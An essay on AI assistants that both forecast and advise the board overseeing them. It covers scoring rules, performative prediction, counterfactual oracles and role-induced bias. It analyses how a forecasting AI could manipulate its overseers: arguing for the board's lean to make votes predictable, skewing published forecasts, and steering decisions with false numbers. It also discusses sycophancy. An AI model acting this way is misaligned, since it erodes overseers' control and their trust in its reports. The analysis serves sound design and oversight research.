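# Keeping prediction and advocacy apart when AI systems advise the people they forecast

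## Forecasting a decision and arguing for one

People who ask an AI assistant about a decision they have not yet made may want to know how it will go, or they may want help making it well. An assistant can do both, often in a single reply. But because the forecast is about the people who receive it, the assistant can make it come true by influencing them. It may also misjudge what they will do while it is trying to influence them. Research on keeping the two jobs apart draws on the theory of how to reward forecasters, the law and psychology of expert witnesses, and experiments with language models that tell users what they want to hear.

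Suppose a review board will meet on Friday to decide whether to release a software system or delay it. On Monday, the board asks its AI assistant what the board will decide and what it should decide. The board is the assistant's *overseer* because it makes the decision and has authority over the assistant. The assistant has the test reports and the minutes of past meetings. It estimates a 0.60 chance of release if it tells the board nothing, and it judges that delay would be better. These views are compatible, just as a doctor can expect a patient to refuse an operation and still think the patient should have it.

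It is now realistic to ask an AI system what a group will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), though the institute had last collected the human predictions in 2024. In *FedSight AI* (2025), language-model agents imitated the deliberation and voting of the committee that sets US interest rates, and they correctly forecast its decisions for 93.75 percent of recent meetings. Those agents had speeches and regional economic reports to work from, whereas a company's review board leaves fewer records.

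### Three outputs in one sentence

Suppose the assistant answers the board like this:

> You will probably want to delay, since a release now is likely to cause trouble.

This is ordinary office English, and it is a mess. "You will probably want to" is a common way of giving advice, but a board member in a hurry could read it as a prediction of delay, the opposite of what the assistant expects. "Likely to cause trouble" gives a chance without a number and leaves open whether waiting would help. The same answer, pulled apart, might run as follows (the outage figures are invented for the example):

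- A *decision forecast*, which is a probability that the overseer will choose a given option: the board will release on Friday with probability 0.60, if it hears nothing from the assistant first.
- Two *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities of some outcome if the overseer chooses a given option: if the board releases on Friday, the chance of a serious outage in the first month of use is 0.30; if it waits four weeks for more testing, the chance is 0.10.
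- A *recommendation*, which is a statement of which option the overseer should choose, with reasons: the board should delay, because an outage would hurt customers far more than a four-week wait.

The word "likely" stood for a probability of 0.30. The split also shows where a board member could disagree. Waiting lowers the chance of an outage by 0.20, so if nothing else is at stake, delay is worth it only if an outage would be more than five times as bad as the wait. A member who thinks the wait would be very bad can accept every probability on the list and still vote to release.

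The outputs also differ in how people can check them. Friday's vote settles the decision forecast. If the board chooses release, the following month settles the forecast for release, but nobody learns whether the 0.10 was right. No single event can show whether the recommendation was right.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that an AI should answer "should I?" questions with conditional forecasts instead of recommendations. It would tell a voter what the country might look like under each candidate, or tell someone thinking of marriage the chance of divorce within five years, and leave the choice to them. In the board's case, the assistant would report 0.30 and 0.10 and make no recommendation. This hides the assistant's values more than it removes them, since somebody still has to pick which outcomes to forecast.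 An assistant that reported the risk of an outage but left out the risk of losing a customer through delay would steer the board toward delay without recommending it.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the condition is itself evidence about the circumstances, a problem Alexander describes in a footnote. Suppose the Democrats would nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez only in an economic crisis, and a crisis would help any Democrat. Her chance of winning if nominated could then be 90 percent, against 50 percent for Gavin Newsom, even if Newsom were the stronger candidate in every circumstance. Similarly, the board is more likely to release if Thursday's last tests come back clean, so a forecaster asked about the chance of an outage "if the board releases" may give a low number only because a release would suggest clean tests. The board needs to know how releasing would affect the chance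 of an outage, given what it knows when it votes.

Language models vary considerably in how far they separate predicting a decision from recommending one. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, criminal justice and three other fields, each with two people who have identical qualifications but differ in race, gender, class or age. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should. In one scenario, two applicants compete for an interview as a field technician. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the applicant from the privileged group would get it, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other. GPT-5.5 declined to favor either applicant on either question. The researchers' separation score compares how often a model treats the pair equally under each question,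 with zero meaning no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14 when the "should" question included an instruction to pick one candidate, and 0.02 without it.

These scores are sensitive to wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single trigger word moved a model's average by as much as 0.46. The scores also measure only whether the answers differ, so a model could separate the questions cleanly and still predict badly. But a model that answers "who will?" with its view of "who should?" is liable to do the same with "will the board release?", and the board could not tell from the forecast number alone.

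### Scoring a forecast

We will know on Friday whether the board released, but that won't be enough to judge the forecast of 0.60, because either result is compatible with it. Judging it requires many forecasts. The assistant has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. With good calibration, the board would release in about 60 of every 100 cases in which the assistant gave 0.60, and in about 20 of every 100 in which it gave 0.20. The meteorologist Glenn Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Even when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained no more than half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

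A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use. In a smaller example of Brier's, rain fell on three days out of ten. Someone who said "30 percent" every day would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier wanted a score that rewards forecasters for distinguishing rainy days from dry ones, and that nobody could improve by reporting something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no events, the modern *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The constant 30 percent scores 0.21 over those ten days, and the actual forecaster in the example scored about 0.095. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures.)

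For the board, suppose the assistant's real estimate of release is 0.60 and consider three numbers it might report.

| Reported chance of release | Score if the board releases | Score if the board delays | Average, if the true chance is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The last column gives 60 percent of the weight to release and 40 percent to delay. Reporting 0.90 earns a better score than reporting 0.60 if the board releases, but a worse one on average. If *q* is the true chance and *p* is the reported one, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only *p*, so the average is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is *proper* if the forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for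 estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Always answering 50 percent earns a score of 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reports difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 tested a year later. The board's 0.24 is worse than both, but no forecaster can expect to do much better on a decision that really is close to a coin toss.

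Developers can train models on such scores directly. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used them as the reward for small language models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to prediction-market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy mostly trained against market prices because single outcomes are a noisy signal. For example, a model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but it still scores badly when the die lands on six.

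All of this assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecaster who can affect it can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable. In the formula above, the term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the board is, and it equals 0.24 when *q* is 0.60. If the assistant could persuade the board to the point where release was 95 percent certain, the term would drop to 0.0475, and the assistant's expected score would be five times better although it had learned nothing. Persuading the board into near-certain delay would work just as well, because the score does not depend on which choice is better.

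### What approval training already teaches

Most assistants are trained using a related kind of prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. In the basic formula, if one clip's total reward is one point higher than the other's, there is a 73 percent chance that the person will prefer it. The agent then learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly.

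Developers of language models use the same scheme with written answers in place of clips. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals are meant to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. A separate reward model predicts what people will approve of, but training disposes the assistant to write it. If the raters favor agreement, the assistant also becomes disposed to agree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when further training makes this disposition stronger.

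But approval is a poor guide to what people will decide. Board members may admire a careful memo in favour of delay and then vote to release. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a model before and after approval training, on 10,050 choices people made in multi-round bargaining, persuasion and other games. The model without approval training predicted the choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Asking the models to predict what a human would do did not close the gap. In one-shot games and simple lotteries, however, the models with approval training predicted better. The researchers favour the explanation that approval training teaches models how people think one ought to behave, which predicts simple choices fairly well but predicts badly once grudges and reputations build up.

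A review board whose members have a long history of arguing with each other is more like the games of several rounds, if it resembles any of them. The result means that a developer should not assume a model that is good at pleasing the board is also good at predicting it. A trained assistant may still be able to forecast. The experiment measured only each model's immediate probabilities for the next word, with no research or reasoning beforehand, and the systems that now match superforecasters are often ordinary commercial models with a research procedure built around them.

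### How each job can spoil the other

Arguing for a decision can distort the forecast of it. An assistant that has spent Monday building a case for delay may start to assume that the board will find the case as strong as it does. Its probability of release may then fall from 0.60 to 0.45 without any new evidence about the board. The assistant could also lower the forecast deliberately, since telling undecided people that a delay is coming anyway can help bring one about.

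A forecast can also distort a recommendation. An assistant that expects a board to approve a release may find reasons to recommend one, either because people like being agreed with (sycophancy) or because confirming the board's inclination makes the board easier to predict. The people who could delay the release then never hear the case for doing so.

### Why ask for both

A board might therefore prefer to ask only for a forecast or only for a recommendation, but it would lose something either way. The forecast shows where an argument is needed. If the probability of release is 0.60, an assistant that favours delay has reason to make its case carefully; at 0.05, it could keep the memo short. People outside the board also use the forecast. Support staff, for example, need to know the likely decision, whatever the assistant thinks of it, so they can decide whether to plan for a busy weekend.

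The recommendation may include an option the board has missed. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a set of tentative draft norms, says the AI should leave the decision to the user but give a recommendation when the user wants one and the AI knows enough. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development. In the suggested reply, the AI questions whether pausing and carrying on are the only choices, and offers a 90-day pause with set criteria for resuming. The review board might similarly have overlooked the option of releasing to a few customers first.

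OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025, over whether to launch an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update did well in standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it, began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, and later described the launch as the "wrong call". Anyone forecasting the decision from the evaluations and trial results would probably have correctly predicted a launch, but somebody still needed to argue for the testers' concern.

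### The order of the work

The designer of an assistant that both forecasts a decision and argues for one has to start by defining the forecasting question. The 0.60 is the chance of release if the board hears nothing, and the chance may be quite different once the board has read the case for delay or the forecast itself. (Researchers call a forecast that changes the chance of what it forecasts *performative prediction*; in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some of 1,305 participants who heard that an AI had predicted their choice reasoned as though it already knew what they would do.) The designer can then keep the argument from influencing the forecast, and the expected choice from influencing the recommendation. The next step is to set rewards, which is harder for conditional forecasts than for a forecast of the vote itself, especially in *decision markets*,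 where the forecasts for each option determine the choice. Then the designer has to decide what the board sees and when. Testing comes last and requires data from many decisions, because a single outcome can't show whether 0.60 was a good forecast.

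## Choosing which decision the assistant should forecast

The assistant estimated a 0.60 probability of release if the board heard nothing from the assistant before deciding. But the board also asked for a recommendation, so it will hear from the assistant first. "What will the board decide?" can therefore refer to either the *unadvised decision*, which the board would make without seeing the assistant's forecast or argument, or the *advised decision*, which it makes after seeing them.

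On Friday, anyone can check a forecast of the advised decision, but the assistant can influence that decision. Forecasting the unadvised decision avoids this problem, but once the board has read the assistant's memo, nobody can observe what it would have done without the memo.

### What the assistant gains by arguing

Suppose the developer uses the Brier score to reward the assistant for accurate forecasts of the advised decision. Suppose also that the assistant always forecasts honestly and knows the board well enough to predict the effect of its own memo.

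| What the assistant does | Chance of release | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for release | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Says nothing | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Argues for delay | 0.45 | 0.2475 |

If the assistant forecasts honestly, each expected score is the chance of release times the chance of delay. The assistant gets its best (lowest) score by arguing for release, although it thinks the board should delay. Release is also the board's *lean*, the option it favours before hearing advice. The board would get an accurate forecast and a well-written case for what it was already inclined to do.

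A memo for delay could also earn 0.16, but only by lowering the chance of release to 0.20. That would mean moving the board by 40 percentage points, compared with only 20 for a memo for release.

Arguing for release improves the expected score by 0.08 compared with silence. For a rough comparison, the two models in the Forecasting Research Institute's post, tested a year apart, differed by 0.015. Because every forecast in the table is honest, a calibration check would not reveal a problem, and somebody would have to notice that the board's decisions were getting easier to predict.

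A designer can handle this in four main ways, which differ in what the board reads before it votes and in what the number means.

| Design | What the board reads before voting | What the number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | The forecast and any advice | The decision after reading both |
| Sealed forecast | The advice only | The decision after reading the advice |
| Forecast conditional on the advice | The advice only | The decision after each memo the assistant might send |
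| Counterfactual forecast | Usually everything, but nothing in a random tenth of decisions | The decision if the board reads nothing |

### Publishing the forecast

The simplest design is for the assistant to tell the board its forecast. To isolate the forecast's effect, suppose the assistant gives no advice and publishes only a forecast *r* for release. Some members dislike being on the losing side, so a high forecast makes them more likely to vote for release, and the chance of release becomes 0.42 + 0.30*r*, or equivalently 0.60 + 0.30(*r* − 0.60). A forecast of 0.60 leaves the chance of release at 0.60, and every ten percentage points above or below that shift the chance three points in the same direction.

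This makes the forecast a performative prediction. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here, solving *r* = 0.42 + 0.30*r* gives 0.60, so an honest assistant would publish 0.60. (The fixed point equals the unadvised chance in this example, but it need not in general.) But 0.60 does not earn the best score.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of release | Expected Brier score |
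|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.23775 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.258 |

As the assistant raises its report above 0.60, the report becomes less accurate but the board becomes more predictable. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so it is small at first and the gain in predictability outweighs it. The assistant scores best by reporting 0.675, which overstates the true chance by 0.0525.

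The assistant gains only 0.00225 over honesty, about a thirty-fifth of what it gained by arguing for release. On these numbers, a designer should worry more about the memo than about the published forecast. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that the same pressure may explain human overconfidence, since when confidence helps people succeed, they do best by being somewhat more confident than the facts justify.

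The first row shows what an advocate of delay might do. By publishing 0.10, the assistant lowers the chance of release to 0.45, as much as its memo for delay would. A reward for accuracy discourages this, because the expected score worsens to 0.37. But an assistant with some other reason to want delay might accept the worse score, and the board would probably not notice, because it would delay 55 percent of the time, and a forecast of 0.10 would then look excellent.

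### Whether an honest number exists

Publishing an honest forecast requires a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, and one may not always exist. The social scientist Herbert Simon, writing about election polls in 1954, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, took up this question when other scholars doubted that anyone could publicly predict the behaviour of people who would hear the prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both used a theorem of Brouwer's to show that a correct public prediction exists if the quantities involved are bounded and people's reactions are continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never causes a sudden jump in behaviour.

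For a single probability, the resulting chance can't be lower than a published forecast of 0 or higher than a published forecast of 1. If the chance changes without jumps as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

Suppose a board wants to be unpredictable, so it releases whenever it reads a forecast of release below 0.50 and delays whenever it reads 0.50 or more. No forecast is correct, because 0.49 makes release certain and 0.50 rules it out. The assistant does best by publishing 0.50 every time, which scores 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the board could score the same, even though the assistant knows exactly how the board will respond to any number. The problem is the jump at 0.50. If the board's chance of release instead fell smoothly with the forecast *r*, as 0.90 − 0.60*r*, there would be a fixed point at 0.5625.

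Later work has both limited and extended the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however people react, if accuracy is judged by whether tests can tell predicted outcomes from real ones, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

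An assistant forecasting for the contrarian board could publish 0.49 in half of all cases and 0.50 in the other half. The board would release after every 0.49 and delay after every 0.50, so anyone who grouped the forecasts as "about 0.50" would find that the board released half the time, as forecast. The assistant would look well calibrated while in effect making every decision itself.

Even where a fixed point exists, the assistant has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the prediction, and may never learn this. In the board's case, the assistant would need to know the 0.42 and the 0.30, but it sees only one vote for each number it publishes. To measure the 0.30 properly, it would have to publish different numbers in similar cases, including some it knows to be wrong.

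It also matters whether board members want to agree with each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even when a correct private one doesn't. A forecast for a board of trackers could come true mainly because the members believed it.

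### What better scoring rules can fix

With the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the true chance equals the strength of the board's reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 0.50. In the board's example, the overstatement is therefore 0.30 × 0.175, or 0.0525. A bound derived in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) implies that the gap can't exceed half the strength of the reaction, or 0.15 here. The paper's simulations found cases that reach the bound whenever the strength is 0.5 or less.

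Changing the scoring rule has limited benefit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, people can react in ways that produce a single fixed point but give some other report a better expected score. They also show that under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react, a specially built rule can bring the highest-scoring report as close to the truth as the designer wants. But that rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect.

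With three or more outcomes, even that option is unavailable, because no proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain level for every reaction of a given strength. The board would face this problem if it considered a third choice, such as releasing to a few customers first. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the best-scoring report differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. These were toy models, and nobody knows how strongly a real board reacts to a forecast.

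There can also be several fixed points. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct if published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent and 0.24 at 60 percent. Among these honest forecasts, 10 and 90 percent therefore score equally well, even though the bank would probably survive if the AI published the first and probably wouldn't if it published the second.

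Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster to treat the outcome's probability as given, instead of as something its report can change. One method is to refit the forecast repeatedly to the outcomes that followed the previous one. If the assistant first published 0.10 to the original board, the chance of release would be 0.45. Publishing 0.45 next would make it 0.555, publishing 0.555 would make it 0.5865, and so on towards 0.60. The forecast would never reach 0.675, because the method doesn't search for a more predictable board at any step.

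This removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, but the forecast still influences it. In the bank example, a forecaster that started just below 60 percent would drift down to 10, and one that started just above would climb to 90. Whether the bank failed could then depend on an arbitrary first guess. With the contrarian board, the method would keep swinging between 0 and 1.

### Sealing the forecast

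A *sealed forecast* avoids these reactions because the assistant records it before the decision and the overseer sees it only afterwards. The board can't react to a number it hasn't read, so the assistant can't improve its score by skewing the number, and an advocate of delay gains nothing by writing 0.10. But the board has to vote without the forecast. Support staff could still read it to plan their weekend, as long as they kept it to themselves.

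Sealing the forecast stops the number from persuading anyone, but the board still reads the memo, so the assistant can still make its forecast come true by arguing. If it chooses its argument first and seals its forecast afterwards, it faces the same choice as before. It can argue for release, seal 0.80 and expect a score of 0.16.

Making the assistant seal its forecast first doesn't solve this. Suppose it seals a 0.60 chance of release on Monday and writes the memo on Tuesday. Its score, where lower is better, will be 0.16 if the board releases and 0.36 if the board delays. A memo for release gives an expected score of 0.20, and a memo for delay gives 0.27. Even if the board never sees the forecast, any forecast above 0.50 gives the assistant a reason to argue for release, and any forecast below 0.50 gives it a reason to argue for delay.

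The board may also react to knowing that a forecast exists. The experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* are relevant here, because participants knew that an AI had predicted their choice but did not see the prediction before choosing. They could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers explained that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes was always worth a dollar more. (This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory.)

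In the first study, 41 of the 100 participants told about an AI prediction gave up the extra dollar and took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 told that a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, with 601 participants, 45.0 percent took only Box B when told about the AI and 15.3 percent when told about a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across the two studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39. The AI could not actually predict anyone's choice. In the first study, for example, the researchers had programmed it to give the same prediction for everybody.

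A third study used hypothetical situations, including one in which a job applicant decides whether to accept a second company's interview after the first company has predicted whether they would. The effect wasn't specific to AI, since participants made the choice that corresponds to taking only Box B in 10.6 percent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's prediction.

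In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted they would take only Box B, and for the other half it always predicted both boxes. Although these predictions never changed, their accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds. The payoffs offer a fairly mundane explanation for this rise, which the researchers describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who took only Box B earned nothing and had good reason to switch. More strikingly, 30.6 percent of that group still took only Box B in the last round.

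In these experiments the prediction determined what people stood to gain, whereas a forecast of a review board's decision, kept in a sealed envelope, has no effect on whether releasing the software is a good idea. The participants were also individuals playing for a few dollars, not committees. The effect on a board is therefore probably smaller, but a cautious designer could tell the board once that the assistant forecasts its decisions and not mention it again before each vote.

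### Making the forecast depend on the advice

The assistant could also give a separate forecast for each memo it might send: 0.80 after a case for release, 0.60 after silence and 0.45 after a case for delay. Support staff could then look up the number for the memo that went out. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that forecasts like these are guaranteed to have a correct answer if the condition covers every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. They also show that no weaker requirement guarantees this if the designer knows only which things can influence which, and not how.

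In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases always leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases always leads it to do nothing, so cases rise. Neither forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Similarly, for the contrarian board, "The board will release if it reads a number below 0.50 and delay otherwise" is a perfectly accurate forecast, provided that the board reads the number but not this sentence.

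That condition applies to the ordinary board too. Members who read that a memo arguing for delay would cut the chance of release by 15 points might feel manipulated and discount the memo. The forecasts would then be influencing them along with the memo, and the 0.45 could be wrong. So either the board shouldn't see these forecasts before it votes, or the assistant must forecast how the board will react to the memo and the forecasts together.

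Conditioning makes the forecasts well defined, but it doesn't remove the assistant's reason to argue for release. All three numbers can be correct, and the assistant is still scored only on the memo it sends. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general for this reason, since a forecaster can gain by steering people into the situation where the outcome is easiest to predict. (A reward for forecasting outages under release and delay has a similar weakness.)

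Their most useful proposal for the board is to score only the forecaster's error, by subtracting from the Brier score an estimate of the part due to the board's unpredictability. An honest assistant then expects a score of zero whether the chance of release is 0.80, 0.60 or 0.45, so it gains nothing by changing the board's mind. The correction would also make 0.60 the best forecast to publish in the earlier example, because it has no error there, unlike a report of 0.675.

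Estimating unpredictability takes several comparable decisions, which can be hard to find. For *n* decisions with the same forecast *f*, in which the board chose release with frequency *m*, the corrected score is (*m* − *f*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1). Suppose the assistant forecast 0.45 in ten similar cases and the board released in six. The squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0267, so the score is about −0.004, which is lower than the zero a perfect forecast would average. A single group can produce a negative score, but the scores are right on average. The method needs at least two decisions per group, and they should have the same underlying chance of release. Two software releases with different test results and different customers may not meet that condition.

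### Sometimes withholding everything

The remaining design has the board make some decisions without the assistant's advice and scores the assistant only on those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automated system later scores the answer against what happened. On all other occasions, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no influence, its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

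In a small experiment, researchers trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of its usual value plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the actual profit was 7.8. The network would have had to predict 10.5 for that company to be correct. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when people did. So the method trains the network to forecast accurately what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and people who read its forecasts need to remember that.

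The assistant gives the board a memo arguing for one option as well as a forecast, so the method must sometimes withhold both. Suppose a random draw selects one decision in ten after the assistant has written the forecast and the memo. If the draw selects Friday's decision, the board receives neither, and the developer scores the forecast against the vote. Otherwise the board reads both and the forecast isn't scored. If only the forecast were withheld, the memo would still influence the decisions that count towards the score, and the assistant would again do best by arguing for release. With both withheld, no argument can improve its score, and its honest forecast is 0.60 whichever option it recommends.

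The draw that picks which forecasts count should come after the assistant has finished making them. If the assistant knew in advance which ones would count, it could put effort into only those. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same order for checking a system's answers, where the answers to check are chosen after the system has given them.

The most obvious drawback is that the board would make about 20 of 200 decisions without any help from the assistant, and in one of those the memo might have prevented a serious outage. The board could exempt its most dangerous decisions, but it would have to choose them before the assistant writes anything, since otherwise an alarming memo could keep a doubtful forecast from being scored. The scores would also be weak evidence of how well the assistant forecasts the exempted decisions.

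Twenty results are also a small sample. If the true chance of release were 0.60 every time, the board would release in 12 of the 20 on average, but 10 or 14 would be unremarkable. A board that makes one decision a week would take about four years to collect even that much evidence. Drawing less often would spare the board some unadvised votes but provide even less evidence. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which applies a similar lottery to human supervision of automated systems, suggests consulting a person in perhaps 0.001 percent of cases. That rate may suit a machine that makes millions of small choices, but this board would almost certainly never see a draw.

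People may also get around the lottery. A board member who receives no memo could ask another chatbot the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a withheld question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's forecast may then account for the second's influence. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes think users would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. They also describe two companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast is made as if nobody will read it, but takes account of the other's, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast. The problem would be worst if the board member's chatbot ran on the same model as the assistant, since it would probably make much the same argument. The board would need a rule against consulting other AI systems on the selected decisions.

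The scoring scheme also doesn't guarantee what the trained model will do. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that restates the proposal in machine-learning terms, lists the possibility that training produces a model with some aim other than accuracy on the selected cases. The developer presumably also rewards the assistant for writing memos that people like, which could push it towards the option the board is leaning towards even if the forecasting reward didn't.

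A designer could have the assistant imagine the withheld cases instead of actually withholding advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose planning model assumes that nobody reads its answers, although people always do. The board would then get advice every time. But no vote would ever test the forecast of 0.60, so the board would have to trust the assistant's model of how members vote without advice. Actually withholding advice would provide that test, but would leave the board without advice in some cases.

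Forecasts made with and without the assistant's memo can also show how much influence the assistant has. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests comparing an oracle's predictions when people will read them with its predictions when they won't. If the assistant forecasts a 0.60 chance of release without its memo and 0.45 with it, it expects the memo to lower that chance by 15 percentage points. An auditor can use this difference to decide which memos to read first, but it doesn't show whether a memo is misleading, because a sound argument can also move a board.

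It makes sense for the assistant to make two forecasts of the review board's decision. The first predicts what the board would decide without advice, and the developer can train and score the assistant on it using the one-in-ten draw. That forecast is of little use to support staff once the memo has gone out, because they need to know what the advised board will do. The assistant can give them a second forecast, 0.45, that the board does not see until after the vote. The developer should not reward the assistant for the accuracy of this one.

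## Keeping arguments from distorting the forecast

An assistant that has just written its memo arguing for delay may lower its forecast of release from 0.60 to 0.45. The lower number is right as a forecast of what the board will decide with the advice, but the forecast of what it would decide without the advice should stay at 0.60, because the assistant learned nothing new about the board by writing the memo.

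Researchers call this mistake *role-induced bias*, a shift in judgement towards the side one has the job of arguing. It can occur without any reward for winning. The one-in-ten draw would penalise it, since reporting 0.45 when the true chance is 0.60 worsens the average Brier score by 0.0225. But the draw yields only about 20 scores in four years, and luck alone typically moves their average by about as much. The designer therefore needs other ways to prevent the bias.

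### People who take a side

The experimental study of this bias in law began with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) and related studies, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read the same case file and predicted how much a judge who had also read it had awarded the plaintiff. On average, the plaintiffs predicted almost twice as much as the defendants (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, *Creating Convergence*, 1997). Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the 1995 experiment in a laboratory (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

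The judge had already ruled, so nobody could change the award by arguing well. This makes the experiment a fair match for forecasting a decision made without advice. In the 1997 version, people also had a reason to be accurate, because they earned money or course credit for guessing close to the real award of $30,560.

Those people were playing the parties to a dispute, but an assistant writing a memo is more like a lawyer. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who took part in mock Supreme Court arguments of a real insider-trading case. The instructor put them in groups of three and assigned the roles, a lawyer for each side and a justice, more or less at random. Afterwards, each student predicted which side would win at the Supreme Court. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would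 win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued against it and 40 percent of the justices.

Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. One class had known for five days, and its gap was about the same size.

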